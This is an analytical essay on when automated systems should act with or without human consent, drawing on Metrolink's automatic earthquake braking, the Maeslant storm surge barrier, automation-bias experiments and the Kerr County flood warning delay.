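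The flood system keeps its gates shut when no answer arrives in time, mainly because a dead phone battery is a poor justification for flooding a campsite. With a 70 per cent chance of a surge and a 20 per cent chance of a late answer, this rule loses an average of 0.2 × ($1.26 million − $0.36 million), or $180,000, per request. An operator who chooses the rule should know that figure and look for ways to reduce it.

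### Metrolink's change to automatic braking

As the window shrinks, q approaches one. The consent gate's loss then approaches that of never acting, and the veto gate's loss approaches that of automatic action. Earthquake alerts for trains are close to this limit, and Metrolink, a commuter railway in Southern California, has tried both human and automatic braking.

Metrolink started using ShakeAlert in September 2021. Luczak's *Metrolink Deploys Earthquake Early-Warning Tech* reports that dispatchers received the alerts and told train crews to slow down or stop by hand. But *ShakeAlert® Earthquake Early Warning in Rail Systems*, a case study from California's emergency management office (Cal OES), says an automatic message went straight to the drivers. In both accounts, a train braked only if a person acted. In Luczak's, two people had to act in succession, and an earthquake 100 kilometres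 away leaves about eight seconds in total for human decisions.

The railway then connected the alerts to positive train control, a safety system that can brake a train without its driver. Automatic braking began on one line in mid-2022 and was available on parts of all seven lines by March 2023. Cal OES cites delayed crew reactions as a reason for the change. Metrolink also made automatic braking less harmful. The system orders a train to slow down or stop depending on the expected shaking, and it stops trains clear of tunnels, bridges and overpasses. Metrolink set the shaking thresholds high enough to avoid frequent disruption.

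On 14 April 2025, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, in San Diego County, triggered automatic brakes that stopped three trains on the San Bernardino Line. Metrolink's *Safety Innovation* (2025) describes this as the first time the automatic brakes had brought trains to a full stop. Trains on other lines received only information or an order to slow down. The San Bernardino Line is more than 100 kilometres from Julian, and an earthquake of that size seldom damages track so far away, so the three stops were probably unnecessary. They also did little harm, because a stopped train can start again. Under the formula, automatic action is the better choice in such cases even if most of the stops are needless.

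### The Maeslant storm surge barrier

A system may be allowed to act unless someone objects even when people have plenty of time to decide. The Maeslant barrier, which closes the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea, gives people most of a day to object. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide, move out from the banks, fill with water and sink to the bottom. The barrier closes automatically if the forecast water level is above 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, measured from roughly mean sea level, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it. A team is always present to monitor the barrier and intervene.

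The first automatic closure at the normal level came during Storm Pia on 21 December 2023. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024), in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on the storm, give the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | The decision computer pages the team |
| 03:00 | The team is complete; the computer expects to close the barrier at 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives a first warning |
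| 16:30 | The port receives the request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | The signals for ships turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates float out |
| 21:30 | Both gates rest on the bottom |
| About 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

The team was to step in if the computer stopped working or seemed about to make a wrong decision, but did not need to. This was in effect a veto gate with a seventeen-hour window.

The formula supports closing the barrier if no one responds, because the barrier protects about two million people and the Pia closure stopped ships for a little over ten hours. A local news report, WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*, says a yearly test closure stops ships for more than fifteen hours. But a needless closure has other drawbacks. River water collects behind the gates, and during Pia it was already higher than the sea by 02:00. The gates may also be damaged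 and still under repair when the next storm arrives. Van den Brink and de Goederen (2017), in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, estimated that the barrier will have to close twice within a month about once in 150 years.

By the end of 2023 the barrier had closed for three storms since entering service in 1997. The first closure was on 8–9 November 2007. *The Netherlands closes all five storm surge barriers* (DutchNews.nl, 2018) reports the second, on 3 January 2018. *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, by Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, states that every closure before Pia, the third storm, was either a test or the result of the operator's intervention. Operators have therefore helped by starting closures that the normal rule would not have started. The expected-loss formula leaves out this benefit because it begins with a request from the system.

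Dutch law allows the Maeslant barrier to fail to close at most once in every 100 times it is needed. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), an official review of the safety standards, lists limits of 1 in 10 for the neighbouring Hartel barrier and 1 in 200 for the barrier on the Hollandsche IJssel. The Maeslant barrier is expected to close for a storm about once in ten years, so its limit permits about one failure in a thousand years.

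Engineers calculate the failure rate with a fault tree, a diagram of how small failures combine into a large one. They cannot verify such a limit by counting, because it would take about 300 faultless closures to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100. *Maeslant Barrier* (Walraven, 2019) describes a tree with about 9,000 basic events. The tree includes both human error and people's ability to correct faults, and the operator updates it twice a year.

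The result depends on what the engineers put into the tree. In a master's thesis, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, Waasdorp (2025) examined three omissions, including the unverified reliability of human interventions. Accounting for them could raise the estimated chance of failure about tenfold or cut it by up to half. A calculated 1 in 100 could become anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 200. Weather adds to the uncertainty. In *The coincidence of severe storm tides and weather conditions*, Bakker (2026) found that the storms that require a closure tend, on balance, to make barriers less likely to close.

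In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of the software, and a program checks whether a stated property holds in every situation the model can reach, rather than in a sample of situations. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the part of the Maeslant software that runs the pumps, valves and dock doors. One property was that the step of opening a dock door finishes only when at least two limit switches indicate that the door is open.

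Of the 40 properties, 36 held as first written. Three more held after rewording, including one that the barrier's experts had deliberately made false to see whether the method would detect it. The last was wrong because it described a function the designers had since dropped. The modelling also exposed a fault in the design document, which allowed more pumps to run after a breakdown than the power supply could support.

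These proofs cover how the barrier moves, but not the separate computer that decides when to close it. The model also simplifies water levels and leaves out some combinations of pump failures. Beers and colleagues mention an older study that found discrepancies between program and specification in one component of the decision computer, which determines whether the water will be too high. In a system that acts when no one responds, the decision software needs this scrutiny at least as much as the pumps do.

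The barrier did not meet its requirements in 2024, according to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, and the operator fixed the most urgent problems that September. Two of the country's six storm surge barriers fell short of their requirements in 2025. In EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), the water-safety adviser Harold van Waveren calls software the biggest risk but says staff can ignore it and close a barrier by hand.

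That reassurance depends on the manual route being separate from the software. Rijkswaterstaat's *BESW 2030* (2025), a summary for companies that might replace the control system, says that the system reaches the end of its life in 2030 and that earlier attempts to replace it failed. The panel of buttons staff use to intervene is part of that system, so staff also need to practise closing the gates without the panel. The yearly test closure would be a good occasion, since Rijkswaterstaat's *Dutch storm surge barriers* (2025) says it also tests the teams on site.

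### The abort switch as an everyday veto gate

Fire-suppression systems in many server rooms and archives allow a human veto. They flood the room with a gas that puts out flames without wetting the equipment. Typically, one smoke detector sounds an alarm and a second starts a countdown, often of about thirty seconds. The system then releases the gas unless someone holds down an abort switch beside the door, for example because they can see that the smoke comes from a burnt-out fan.

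When nobody responds, it is sensible for the system to release the fire-suppression gas, because silence usually means that the room is empty. The gas then can't harm anyone, and nobody is there to put out the fire by hand. A needless release requires a refill and causes some downtime, while a real fire may destroy the room.

The switch normally works only while someone presses it, so the veto lasts only while a person is there to maintain it. The American standard for these systems, NFPA 2001, requires constant pressure so that nobody can leave the system switched off by accident, and it lets a manual release override the abort. The flood system could similarly require an engineer who stops the phone alert to renew the veto every two minutes. An engineer who fell asleep again would then not cancel the alert for the whole night.

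A veto can fail to protect the person most at risk from a carbon dioxide fire suppression system. The concentration that puts out a fire can kill, and someone who has collapsed in the room cannot press a switch to stop the release. Operators protect maintenance workers by locking the gas supply shut before the workers go in.

### Asking two people

Designers often require two approvals for a dangerous action. Whether this helps depends on how the two answers are combined. The table is for two people who judge independently, each with the same q, d and m as before.

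| Rule for approval | Average loss if a false action costs 20 | Average loss if a false action costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| One person must approve | 13.8 | 53.8 |
| Both must approve | 22.3 | 36.3 |
| Either may approve | 5.4 | 71.3 |
| Either may refuse, but one approval is enough if the other person is silent | 8.3 | 32.2 |

Requiring both approvals cuts the loss by a third when a false action is very expensive. It also makes a missing answer more likely, because both people answer in time in only 77 per cent of cases. The last rule keeps most of the protection. Either person can stop the action by refusing, but one unreachable person cannot block it.

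The benefit of requiring two approvals comes entirely from the two people judging independently. If the second person repeats the first one's answer, the average loss in the expensive case is 55.8, slightly worse than asking one person. Two engineers may come close to this when they look at the same screen and the junior one answers second. At the dam, the second person should check something else, for example by phoning the farm upstream, and should answer before hearing what the first decided.

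The two-person rule for launching nuclear missiles is meant to prevent one officer from launching alone. It can do so even if both officers rely on the same information, but it gives little protection against a false warning that both believe.

### Authority in advance and partial actions

The agreement that the engineer and the farmers' representative make before a storm can replace the night-time approval altogether. It would let the system release a stated amount of water by itself if readings from both gauges and the rain radar exceed stated levels before 6 a.m. This partly answers the objection about who may impose the harm, since the farmers have taken part in the decision. The campers have not taken part, so somebody would have to clear the campsite before any release.

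Written conditions can be slightly less accurate than an engineer and still perform as well, because an engineer may sleep through an alarm. In the expensive case, if the conditions wrongly block 5 per cent of real releases, as the engineer does, they need to block only 58 per cent of false ones to perform as well as an engineer who blocks 60 per cent. But they don't cover anything that wasn't foreseen when they were written, such as a gauge damaged that afternoon. The permission should therefore lapse in the morning, and either party should be able to withdraw it during the night.

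The Maeslant closing level is a permanent agreement of this kind. During Pia, the official forecast for Rotterdam was exactly 3.00 metres, assuming the barrier stayed open. A committee meeting that afternoon could easily have spent an hour debating whether that was high enough to close it.

Starting with a partial action leaves more time to decide. The Maeslant gates float out half an hour before they start to sink, and Metrolink's system can slow a train without stopping it. The dam gates take twenty minutes to open, so the system could start opening them as soon as it requests permission and pause when they are a quarter open. If the water then stays within the river's banks, a false alarm would waste only a little of the summer supply.

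The system carries out the first quarter of the opening, which takes five minutes, while the engineer is still deciding. This gives the engineer ten minutes to answer instead of five. For an engineer within reach, the chance of a late answer falls from 20 to about 2 per cent, and the average cost of keeping the gates shut when no answer comes falls from $180,000 to about $20,000 per request. If the ten minutes pass without an answer, the system closes the gates again, because otherwise the partial opening would become a release that nobody had approved.

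## Can people catch the system's errors in the time they have?

The comparison of gates assumed an engineer who rejects 60 per cent of false requests and 5 per cent of true ones. Both figures are invented, and a short time limit could change either. In experiments, the direction of time pressure's effect varies, so a designer can't simply assume that hurry makes people more compliant and allow for it.

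### Time pressure and reliance on the machine

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, 2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged twenty images unaided and, at least two weeks later, the same twenty with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of that threshold as the true percentage.

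In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. Half of these cases occurred under the countdown. Those estimates missed the true value by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without the countdown.

Both results are uncertain because there were so few cases. The experiment might not have clearly detected a rise in the rate from 7 to 11 per cent, and chance could explain the difference in size. Some experts would also have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice. And the 7 per cent is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how likely an expert is to accept wrong advice.

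The AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average, but it led experts to correct only 29 wrong answers and to change 38 right answers to wrong ones. A dam gate either opens or stays shut, so these counts matter more for a release decision than the average improvement.

A follow-up study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), analysed the same 28 experts. It treated each final estimate as a blend of the expert's own earlier estimate and the AI's. The two estimates had nearly equal weight, and the AI's weight grew under the countdown. This fits the earlier result, because hurried experts may follow wrong advice no more often than others but move further towards it when they do.

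Other experiments have found a clearer increase in reliance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automatic aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. The 2024 pathology paper cites an earlier study by Rice and other colleagues, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), as evidence of the same increase.

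It contrasts that study with Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020), which it cites as evidence of reduced reliance. Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Their main results concern performance and depended on when people saw the aid's advice. If people saw the advice before inspecting the X-ray, time pressure made them less accurate with or without the aid. If they inspected the X-ray first, time pressure reduced accuracy only for those who had no aid.

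The two tasks differed in several ways, so no single cause explains the contrast, but one likely cause is which part of the decision the time limit shortened. Cao and colleagues separately varied the time people had to form a first answer and the time they had to revise it after seeing the AI's advice. Shortening the time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time for revision usually reduced it, presumably because people with no time to reconsider keep the answer they have. In Rice's task, the time limit instead left people less time to evaluate a recommendation they already had.

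The engineer at the dam is in the second position, because the request to open the gates is already on the phone and a short window mainly cuts the time for checking it. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* used a search task in which people uncovered a picture with a mouse. They looked at less of the picture when they were hurried, and also when they had an automated aid. People using the aid always did worse than the aid did alone.

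### Approving wrong requests and refusing right ones

Most of these experiments report overall accuracy, which mixes the two errors. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, published enough detail to separate them. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether the two photographs showed the same person. They then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. Participants knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time.

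People were right in 65 per cent of cases when working alone and in 79 per cent when they had the system's answer. If they had accepted every answer, they would have been right in 92 per cent. The table, a rough calculation from the published totals, shows where that 13-percentage-point gap came from.

| | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person's first answer differed from the system's | 33% | 44% |
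| Share of those who then gave way | 49% | 40% |
| Person's final answer still differed | 17% | 27% |

The people in the bottom row rejected 27 per cent of the system's wrong answers and 17 per cent of its right ones, the two rates that the choice of gate depends on. A rejection was therefore only weak evidence that the system was wrong. When these people disagreed with the system, they accepted its answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

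In the dam release example, asking the hypothetical engineer reduced the average loss whenever the probability of a real surge was between 22 and 89 per cent. With a person who performed like Hua's participants, that range would shrink to between 37 and 51 per cent. Outside this narrower range, the operator would do better to follow the computer's probability without asking anyone. Hua's participants were tested on faces, and a trained engineer may do far better with floods, but a designer who assumes so should have evidence.

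Participants who saw the faces for two seconds were less accurate on their own but gained more from the system, so their final accuracy was almost the same as everyone else's. On the pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer reduced the share of correct responses by 44 per cent after a two-second view, 45 per cent after five seconds and 31 per cent after ten. Errors may therefore be harder to catch in a hurry, but Hua and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the time limits. Each participant saw only two system errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

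Operators who refuse a correct request, unlike those who approve a false one, are often reacting to earlier false alarms. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021), a study of airport security screeners, describes this cry-wolf effect in operators of automatic alarms. Suppose a fault shared by both river gauges sends the engineer three or four false release requests a year, while a correct one comes every three years. An engineer who learns from this to refuse every request will be right about ten times in a row and then wrong when the flood comes. The same engineer would get a perfect score on a test that contained only false requests.

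### Deciding before seeing the advice

If advice discourages people from checking, the designer could ask for their own judgement before showing the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for treating them. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one otherwise.

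In the main experiment, 316 people worked for twenty minutes. Half of them saw a clock with a recommended limit of sixty seconds per puzzle, although they could take longer. In the table, an inferior medicine scores half a point, and "poor advice" means any recommendation other than the best.

| Arrangement | Score | Time per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no clock | 66% | 86 seconds | – |
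| No AI, with clock | 51% | 44 seconds | – |
| Advice first, no clock | 77% | 76 seconds | 41% |
| Advice first, with clock | 74% | 41 seconds | 59% |
| Own answer first, no clock | 79% | 79 seconds | 36% |
| Own answer first, with clock | 76% | 55 seconds | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, time pressure raised the share of poor advice they followed from 41 to 59 per cent. Under time pressure, people who had to answer before seeing the advice followed less of it, but took fourteen seconds longer. Scores were about the same either way, because people who rely heavily on the AI also follow more of its good advice.

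Whether to take the fourteen seconds depends on the action. A controller with only eight seconds to approve an earthquake alert can't. The engineer at the dam has enough time and more reason to use it, because an unnecessary release does much more harm than an inferior alien medicine. The phone could show the gauge readings and ask whether a surge is coming, then show the computer's forecast and request only after the engineer answers.

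An engineer who answers first can still be swayed by the computer. Hua's participants also answered first, yet they abandoned their answers in 40 per cent of the cases where they had correctly disagreed with the machine. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which statistically combining separate human and machine answers was more accurate than using either alone. The flood system could apply this by recording the engineer's first answer and calling a second person whenever it differs from the computer's, even if the engineer gives way a few seconds later.

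Swaroop and colleagues also found that hurrying can become a habit. In a first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. Those who had already worked under time pressure stayed fast after it was removed. An engineer who regularly has two minutes to stop a phone alert may likewise rush a release decision when they have five.

The effect of the order also depended on the person. Some participants followed poor advice much more often than others, and their behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the last ten. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised these participants' score from 55 to 70 per cent. The more sceptical participants were just as accurate when they saw the advice first, and they were faster. A designer who can't choose who will be on duty should probably plan for engineers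 who tend to follow poor advice.

### Approval and veto in cockpits and drone control

The formula for comparing gates assumed that a person who answers judges equally well at a consent gate and a veto gate. Few experiments have tested this directly. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people supervise one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The automation waited for the operator's approval, went ahead unless the operator objected, or left the work to the operator. For some participants, the automation's proposals were wrong 5 per cent of the time. Operators performed clearly better with approval than with either veto or manual control. An operator who must approve each proposal has to at least look at it, while a veto allows the operator to attend to something else.

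The study tested only twelve people, who handled a steady stream of proposals at a console. The result is still a reason to test the engineer separately at each gate, because the engineer may catch a smaller share of errors at a veto gate than the designer measured with consent requests.

Even professionals can approve an automated action without noticing a problem with it. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. In each, either an instruction from air traffic control had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry out the instruction in an unsuitable way. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. A request to open the dam gates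 should therefore list everything the command will do, because an engineer who expects one gate to open may not notice that the plan opens two.

Explanations of a system's decisions can make people less critical, even when meant to help them catch errors. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) tested explanations of what a group of small drones was doing and why. In one scenario, five domain experts accepted a wrong autonomous action and believed that the drones had found a person who was not there. The study concluded that explanations made automation bias worse. An explanation from the same software that made the mistake provides no new evidence, even if it sounds reasonable.

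People added value in field trials where they could do more than accept or reject. Robinson (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran sixteen search missions with teams of robots, some with an operator who could step in at any time and others without one. The teams with an operator found more objects but were slower to respond to information from the robots. Among other things, the operators sent robots to promising areas and guided them through difficult spaces. These missions support giving people control of the search, but provide little evidence about whether the same people would have caught a false detection.

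### One button press on a defibrillator

Comparing semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators comes close to isolating the effect of a single confirmation. A semi-automatic model analyses the patient's heart rhythm, decides whether to give a shock, and waits for the user to press a button. A fully automatic model gives the shock after a warning, without a button press. The button is a consent gate, meant mainly to make the user check that nobody is touching the patient.

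In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 236 first-year medical students to one of the two models and asked them to treat a manikin. The students tried again a week later, after a fifteen-minute lecture. They had no fixed deadline for delivering a shock, but each trial ended after four minutes.

| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
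|---|---|---|
| Time to shock, first attempt | 77.5 seconds | 85.2 seconds |
| Time to shock, after the lecture | 55.0 seconds | 59.6 seconds |
| Safe shock, first attempt | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Safe shock, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |

Surprisingly, the students with the button were faster. The automatic model's programming accounts for three seconds of the difference, which leaves 4.7 seconds on the first attempt and 1.6 on the second. Beckers and colleagues suspect that the software and its voice prompts explain part of the rest. Pressing a button takes almost no time when the person is already kneeling beside the device, but an engineer who is asleep at home would need longer.

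Three students failed to deliver a shock with the automatic model on the second attempt because they looked for a shock button and switched the device off by mistake. Designers who remove a confirmation step therefore need to make it obvious that nobody has to press anything.

*Efficacy of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Using Automatic Compression—Defibrillation Apparatus* used pigs and manikins to test a machine that also automated chest compressions. In the pigs, the typical delay between charging and the shock was three seconds with the machine and eight with conventional treatment. The automated compressions may account for some of the difference, so it is not a clean measure of the delay the button adds.

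The button also did not provide the protection that might justify it. In *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2007) placed a bystander next to untrained rescuers. Both bystander and rescuer were safe in 23 of 68 trials with the automatic model, but in only 15 of 82 with the semi-automatic one. The researchers suggest that the automatic model's additional instructions may have helped. A spoken warning to stand clear may protect people better than a button, although most trials were unsafe with either model.

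The manikin in Beckers's trial always needed a shock, so the students never had a wrong decision to catch. The trial measured how much confirmation delays a correct action and how often it prevents one. It could not measure how often a person would stop a wrong action, and stopping wrong actions is the main reason to require human consent at the dam.

### Feeling in control

Designers often ask operators whether they feel in control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' sense of control with what they did. Twenty-four people in a driving simulator repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road while automation did much of the steering. Once in each automated run, the car started to steer towards a motorcyclist without an alarm, and only the driver could prevent a crash. The drivers knew such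 failures might happen. After each run, they rated from one to ten whether they had had enough control.

Drivers who rated themselves as more in control tended to react more slowly to the silent failure, the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected.

George and colleagues suggest that drivers who react late feel more in control because they have to make a bigger correction. Another result contradicts the more obvious explanation, that drivers who feel in control become complacent. The drivers used two kinds of steering. In one, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel all the time, and in the other the automation let go when the driver pushed hard enough. Drivers felt more in control with the first kind, and also reacted faster with it.

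The evidence is preliminary, as George and colleagues say. They tested fifteen links between ratings and behaviour, and if none were real, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result this strong. The study still gives designers a good reason not to accept a high rating as evidence that an operator can intervene in time, though it doesn't prove that feeling in control makes people slow.

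Confidence in a particular answer is a little more useful. Before seeing the system's answer, Hua's participants were right 74 per cent of the time when they said they were "definitely" sure, and 57 per cent when they said they were guessing. But after seeing it, they chose "definitely" 44 per cent of the time, up from 34. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts who were confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were confident when using it relied on it more. If the flood system has the engineer rate their confidence, it should do so before showing the forecast.

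### From experiments to the control room

The laboratory tasks were short, frequent and mostly harmless, and a control room is different in ways that could change both kinds of error.

The largest difference between these experiments and the dam is that release requests are rare. Hua's participants compared 78 pairs of faces in about twenty minutes, and George's drivers met eight failures in one session. With two sound, independent gauges, an engineer at the dam would see a release request about once every three years. Participants could learn during the experiment how often the machine was wrong. The engineer has to judge this from training, or from lower-tier alarms that come from a single gauge and are false far more often.

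The time limits in these experiments are closer to the hypothetical engineer's than they seem. The engineer has a five-minute window but spends much of it waking up and logging in, which leaves only about two minutes to read the gauges and decide. That is much longer than the two seconds people had to view a face, but it is within a factor of three of the time people spent on Swaroop's puzzles under time pressure. An engineer who wakes late may have less. The engineer may also be taking other calls, whereas most of these experiments gave people a single task, so even two minutes may be optimistic.

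Training probably helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. The pathologists and the Boeing pilots were professionals, and both groups let wrong outputs through. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, more experienced experts relied less on the AI. They should therefore approve fewer false requests, but they may also refuse more true ones.

Real stakes could make people better or worse at catching the system's errors. The pathologists were unpaid volunteers, and Swaroop's participants earned $7, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each group. People may check more carefully when lives depend on the answer, but they may also find it harder to overrule a computer if they expect to be blamed for a flooded town. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger, so a designer should not assume that people will catch more errors in a real emergency than they did in the laboratory.

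Night work raises a similar uncertainty. Reichenbach (2011), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, noted that research had paid little attention to how the operator's state changes the effects of automation. Tired people might accept requests to save effort, or they might distrust their own alertness and check more. An engineer woken at three in the morning has also had no time to become fully alert, unlike one who has stayed awake through a long shift. Results from rested participants are therefore a weak basis for setting the night-time window.

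In tasks as different as luggage screening and face matching, people missed some of the machine's errors and overruled some of its correct answers, so a designer can expect both to happen at the dam. The rates of 27 and 17 per cent come from face matching and are less likely to hold at the dam.

### What made confirmation useful

In two of the clearest cases, whether people improved on the system depended on what they could check. The AI in Swaroop's study would have scored 70 per cent on its own. Participants who were less inclined to follow poor advice beat that score, with and without time pressure, and also beat people who worked without AI. The symptoms and treatment rules stayed on the screen, so participants could check each recommendation against them. In the face-matching task, the photographs had already disappeared when the system's answer arrived, so people could only decide whether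 to trust the system or their memory.

People also need to check the system against information that isn't affected by the same error. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), another analysis of the 28 pathology experts, found that they relied more on the AI when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one. The paper also describes an earlier study of ear infections in which almost no physician revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it. An engineer who reads a jammed gauge and then sees a forecast based on the same gauge will feel confirmed in the same way. A call to the farm upstream could reveal the error, because the farmer can see the river directly.

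People don't always use the information they have. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes people who used an automatic aid to manage faults in a simulated plant. Some of those who followed wrong advice had not checked all the relevant readings. Others had looked at readings that contradicted the advice, but either discounted them or failed to take them in. If the second gauge shows no surge, or the rain radar shows a dry valley, the request on the engineer's phone should therefore display that conflict clearly beside the approval button instead of leaving it in a table of readings.

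Practice can help people use such cues. After one attempt and a short lecture, Beckers's students cut their average time to a shock from 81 to 57 seconds, and slightly more of them gave it safely. The trial can't separate the effect of the lecture from that of the first attempt. Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. The engineer's drills should therefore include false requests, but also true ones, or the engineer will learn to refuse every request.

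All of this takes time. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people given more time to decide were less likely to stay close to an AI's recommendation and more likely to use their own knowledge. If calling the farm adds two minutes to the engineer's median response time of three minutes, half the answers will miss a five-minute window. Partially opening the gates allows ten minutes, and only about 12 per cent of answers will miss that window. An operator who wants the farm called before the engineer answers has to provide the longer window or arrange for someone else to phone while the engineer is still waking up.

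## When authorisation delays a warning

The flood system sends one request to one engineer. A public warning takes four steps, often carried out by four different people: noticing the danger, deciding to warn people, writing the message and sending it. In three recent disasters, the message went out long after somebody had asked for it or drafted it. The delay occurred at a different step in each, although slow authorisation is a common explanation for all three.

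### Kerr County, Texas

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people in Kerr County, and two more were still missing a year later. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter near the village of Hunt radioed the sheriff's dispatchers to ask for a CodeRED, a phone message to residents who have signed up. In recordings that CBS News reviewed, a dispatcher replied, "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor."

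The reply made the supervisor look like the cause of the delay. But four weeks later the sheriff, Larry Leitha, told state legislators that a sergeant had approved the request after one minute and the message did not go out for another 40 minutes (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* gives the sending time as 5:01. The table combines this testimony with emergency-call records and the federal timeline in the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026).

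| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones in parts of the county, including Hunt |
| About 3:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:39–3:43 | The Weather Service tries the county's emergency coordinator once and the sheriff's office three times, without getting through |
| 3:57 | The first emergency call comes from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp upstream of Hunt |
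| 4:03 | The Weather Service sends phones a flash flood emergency, its gravest alert |
| 4:22 | The firefighter asks for a CodeRED |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves it |
| 5:01 | The CodeRED goes out |
| 5:10 | The gauge at Hunt gives its last reading, 37.5 feet |
| About 5:30 | The emergency coordinator wakes up |

Early coverage gave much longer delays. KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, reported at least 90 minutes, and Good Morning America (2025) nearly six hours. The county would not say when it had sent alerts, so reporters relied on those residents had received. Six hours after 4:22 is after 10 a.m., which suggests that the longest figure was measured to a late message rather than the first. KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025) later said the station had seen no record of a CodeRED before 5:34, which would make the delay 72 minutes.

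The sheriff's time is probably right. City records in The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025) show that Kerrville's police chief received a CodeRED about Hunt at 5:02. The claim that approval took one minute has weaker support because it comes from the head of the office whose conduct was in question. A former county IT director quoted by KSAT (2025) said that a supervisor's approval was standard practice but a wait of over an hour was not.

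If the sheriff is right about both times, approval took one minute and sending took 38. Leitha said that the two dispatchers on duty were overwhelmed. The Kerr County Lead's *911 Audio Reveals System Overwhelmed as 28 Died at Camp Mystic* reports 51 emergency calls across the county between 3 and 4 a.m. and 121 in the next hour. As an illustration, assume that calls reached each dispatcher at random, averaging one a minute, and that the message took five uninterrupted minutes to write and send. Only 0.7 per cent of five-minute periods would have been free of calls. If the message had taken thirty seconds, 61 per cent of thirty-second periods would have been free.

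The two official reports of 2026 don't account for the 38 minutes. The inspector general examined the Weather Service, and the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concentrates on the camp. But both show that the county had lost far more time before the firefighter called. The county's emergency plan listed notifying the public and evacuating low-lying areas as possible steps after a flash flood warning. The warning came at 1:14, and for the next 188 minutes nobody asked for a county alert. The county judge, who heads emergency management, was out of town, and the coordinator was ill and asleep, "with no delegate at the watch", in the committees' words.

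The plan named the fire marshal as next in line, but an order of succession is little help at 3 a.m. if nobody knows that the first person on it is asleep. The Weather Service did not reach the coordinator until 6:19 a.m.

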